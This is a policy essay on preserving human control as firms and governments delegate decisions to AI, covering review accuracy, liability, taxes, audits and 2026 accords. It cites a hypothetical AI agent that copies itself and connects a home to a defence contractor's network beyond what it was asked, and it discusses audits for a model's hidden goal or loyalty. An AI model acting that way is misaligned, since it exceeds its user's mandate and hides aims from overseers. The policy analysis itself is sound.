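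A simple calculation shows how a diligent reviewer can do harm. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer corrects 20 of the errors but also overturns 30 of the 950 correct decisions, which leaves 60 wrong decisions instead of 50. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors she corrects and *f* the share of correct decisions she spoils, her review improves accuracy only when

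*ce* > *f*(1 − *e*).

If the system improved to 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and she still corrected 40 per cent of them, her review would lower overall accuracy once she spoiled more than about 1 in 250 correct decisions. Reviewing every case therefore becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as AI improves.

Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. This evidence would then go through democratic review. An agency could also have caseworkers decide a hundred randomly chosen claims without seeing the software's answers. This would take a tenth of the time, give a rough estimate of how often the system is wrong, and maintain the skills people would need to replace it.

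Competition discourages voluntary review, because a firm that pays for it has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. A legal duty works better than voluntary review if it applies to every seller in the market, including foreign ones, as the European rules broadly do. Even then, firms can save money by shortening each review from ten minutes to ten seconds, so inspectors would have to check how often reviewers change a result and whether those changes are right.

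### Liability for harm

Liability lets a firm delegate decisions to AI but makes it pay for the harm. In the earlier example of ten banks, delegating earned a bank $3 million and caused $10 million of harm, of which the bank bore only $1 million. If a court makes the bank compensate the others for the remaining $9 million, delegating leaves it $7 million worse off, so it keeps its loan officers.

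The same reasoning works for any firm. Without liability, a firm with gain *g* delegates when *g* > *h*/*N*, where *h* is the total harm and *N* the number of firms that share it. Full liability adds a payment of *h* − *h*/*N*, so the firm's net gain becomes

*g* − *h*/*N* − (*h* − *h*/*N*) = *g* − *h*.

A firm now delegates only if *g* > *h*. The number of competitors no longer matters, and the rule works equally well when the victims are members of the public. The rule still allows useful delegation, since a bank that gained $12 million could pay for the harm and still profit. But a firm may refuse to delegate when most of the benefit goes to customers and the firm can't charge them for it.

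Courts rarely charge the full harm in practice. If victims could trace only a fifth of the $9 million to the bank, it would pay $1.8 million, bear $1 million itself and still gain $0.2 million by delegating. Tracing harm to those responsible may also get harder. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' systems, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the connection.

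Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity run by AI but owned by identifiable people. It would own property, and the law would recognise its actions only if they carried its digital certificate. People harmed by the corporation could therefore find its owners. They could also sue the corporation itself, which matters when the owners could not have prevented the harm. Because AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, the researchers expect them to avoid actions that would make the corporation lose its assets.

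This would improve tracing, but it would also give AI systems lawful control of property, which could speed up the loss of human influence. The paper discusses gradual disempowerment among the objections to its proposal. Liability also can't easily cover a loss of influence. A worker who loses bargaining power because thousands of firms automated has no single firm to sue, and a court would struggle to put a monetary value on a weaker vote. Some more ordinary harms aren't covered either. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to software sold after 9 December 2026, compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a loan wrongly refused.

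### Competition law

Competition law could limit the power of AI suppliers by blocking mergers, or by requiring a supplier to let customers move their data and instructions to a rival. Customers who can leave have more control over what the system does. Regulators can also restrict the information that firms share through software. In 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. The settlement would stop RealPage from using the landlords' recent private data to recommend rents. Restrictions like this wouldn't prevent separate programs from learning to keep prices high on their own. Banning the high prices themselves would require regulators to show what a competitive price would have been, and could punish firms that had only reacted to a rival's price.

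More competition among suppliers would make it harder for one company to control an economy, but it could also increase the pressure on customers to delegate. With more banks, each bears a smaller share of the harm it causes, so breaking up a large bank without charging the resulting banks for that harm could make matters worse. The law may also stop firms from resisting this pressure together. If ten banks agreed to keep human loan officers, a regulator might treat this as an agreement among competitors not to cut costs. A law requiring human loan officers would avoid this problem, as would a narrow exemption for such agreements under public supervision.

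### Taxes on AI use

A tax could slow automation or replace lost revenue, but these aims call for different taxes. In the seven-firm example from *The AI Layoff Trap*, each automated job costs the industry $35 a day in sales, and the firm that automates it bears only $5 of that loss. A tax of $30 a day on each automated job would make that firm bear the full amount. Firms would then automate 35 per cent of jobs instead of 65 per cent, and the lower share gives them the highest joint profit. But a tax office would have trouble deciding what counts as an automated job, especially in a new firm that never employed anyone.

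*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI use instead. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and suppliers already charge for them. At a 10 per cent rate, a supplier that billed $1 for tokens would pay 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer used them. Countries without their own AI companies would therefore collect revenue too.

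The main purpose is to replace taxes on work. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

(1 − *α*)/(1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)),

where *α* is the share of income that goes to capital and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum falls from 46 per cent to about 10 per cent as capital's share rises from 40 to 90 per cent.

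The token tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that used AI to approve loans would pay nothing, so the tax would do little to protect its loan officers' jobs. The tax would also make AI more expensive for poorer users if suppliers passed on the cost.

The tax would also be hard to enforce. Suppliers could under-report tokens, and outside checks on their counts aren't yet reliable, so auditors would need access to the models themselves. Companies could avoid the tax by running free models on their own computers. AI developers might move to countries with lower taxes, and powerful governments might defend them. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries could resist such pressure better than one alone.

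They also argue for adopting the tax before governments lose their reasons to serve citizens. The tax could replace lost revenue, but it wouldn't restore those reasons.

### Shared ownership of AI capital

If people owned the machines, they could receive income without depending on wages. In the earlier example, an economy automated all its work and grew from 100 to 300. Wages were 60 before automation, and a public fund that owned a fifth of all capital would receive the same amount afterward. Buying a fifth of every company would be very expensive, so a government would have to start early or accept shares in place of some taxes. Competition threatens public ownership less than it threatens human review, because a company's costs don't depend on who owns its shares.

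Who controls the fund matters as much as how much it owns. Alaska has invested part of its oil income since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 its governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's highest court ruled that he could. Kazakhstan's government is the only shareholder in Samruk-Kazyna, a fund that holds national companies. Shares held in citizens' own names would be harder to take away and could carry votes. But poorer people might soon sell them unless the law prevented it, and millions of small shareholders would struggle to act together.

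### Equal access to AI

If only the executive has capable AI, legislatures and courts may have to accept its forecasts. In 1974 the US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office, partly so that it would no longer depend on the president's staff for budget figures. A legislature could likewise have its own AI systems and specialists, with a legal right to the data behind the government's proposals. Opposition parties and public defenders would need access too. The cost would be small compared with most state budgets. Some systems would need strict security because they could also help with cyberattacks.

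In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this would raise the chance that the person with formal authority knows enough to disagree. Danaher doubts that personal AI assistants would solve the problem for ordinary citizens, because companies and governments would still have more data and someone else would have designed the assistant. He also notes that in chess, teams of people and computers did best when the person deferred to the computer. A parliament is better placed than a citizen because it can demand data and hire people to test its systems. But it would gain little by buying the same model from the same supplier as the ministry, since both could make the same mistake.

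A government with a majority could threaten access by refusing the money or the data. A guaranteed budget and a right to go to court for the data would offer some protection. Market competition poses little threat, because access isn't a cost that firms can cut to beat their rivals.

### Outside audits

An audit can show whether a system follows its stated rules, treats groups differently or has a hidden loyalty. To find a hidden loyalty, the auditor may need access to the system's inner workings and training data, as suggested by an Anthropic exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden goal. Developers have reason to resist giving this access because it is expensive and exposes trade secrets.

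Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. AI is harder to measure than pollution, but AI developers have much the same incentives as the factories.

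Firms may also avoid an audit if they can decide whether the rule applies to them. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may not have used such software, but the law let employers judge this for themselves. Competition is less likely to weaken an audit rule when a company can't sell its system until it passes the audit.

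### AI that helps more people take part

AI could also make it easier to involve the public in decisions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built and tested with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose one. Members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

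Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements reflected minority criticisms as well as the majority's view. The researchers found similar results in an online assembly chosen to resemble the British population.

The mediators in the comparison were other participants, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms a skilled mediator. The system also doesn't check facts, and participants never spoke to one another, although such conversation is much of what ordinary deliberation offers. The final statement had no practical consequences, but people arguing over a real tax might exaggerate their objections to influence it. Whoever runs the system could also influence the wording, so the system would need the same audits as any other public software.

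A simpler tool, Pol.is, lets people vote on one another's short statements and identifies those that otherwise opposed groups support. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a workshop on AI and democracy where 57 participants used it to vote on 33 statements. They most strongly rejected the statement that by 2036 people would be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want. Participants were interested enough to attend, so their views may not be typical, but the Collective Intelligence Project's much broader survey also found strong demand for AI that helps people make their own informed choices.

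These tools are cheap and could let thousands of people comment on a law in detail, but they don't force a government to consider the comments. A law could require ministers to respond publicly to an assembly's proposals or put them to a referendum.

### What the laws and accords of 2026 require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic and OpenAI had also pledged that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but they could withdraw that pledge too.

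State laws go further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow them, and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, developers of the most capable general models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. These laws can expose a dangerous system, but they don't reserve any decision in government or business for a person.

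An agreement between states could protect a country that limits AI from losing ground to one that doesn't. In 2024 the presidents of two rival countries, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did so in a statement, not a treaty with inspections. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither step obliges either country to limit its use of AI.

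A stronger agreement would need a way to catch cheating. That is harder than counting missiles, because inspectors can't easily tell whether an officer studied a recommendation for twenty minutes or approved it in two seconds. They could more easily monitor large data centres and advanced chips. Irwin and colleagues cite a proposal for an international register of such chips and recommend studying whether it is feasible. Such monitoring could reveal a secret effort to build a much more powerful system, but it would reveal little about who makes the decisions in a ministry. Each country's own courts, legislature and press would still have to find that out.
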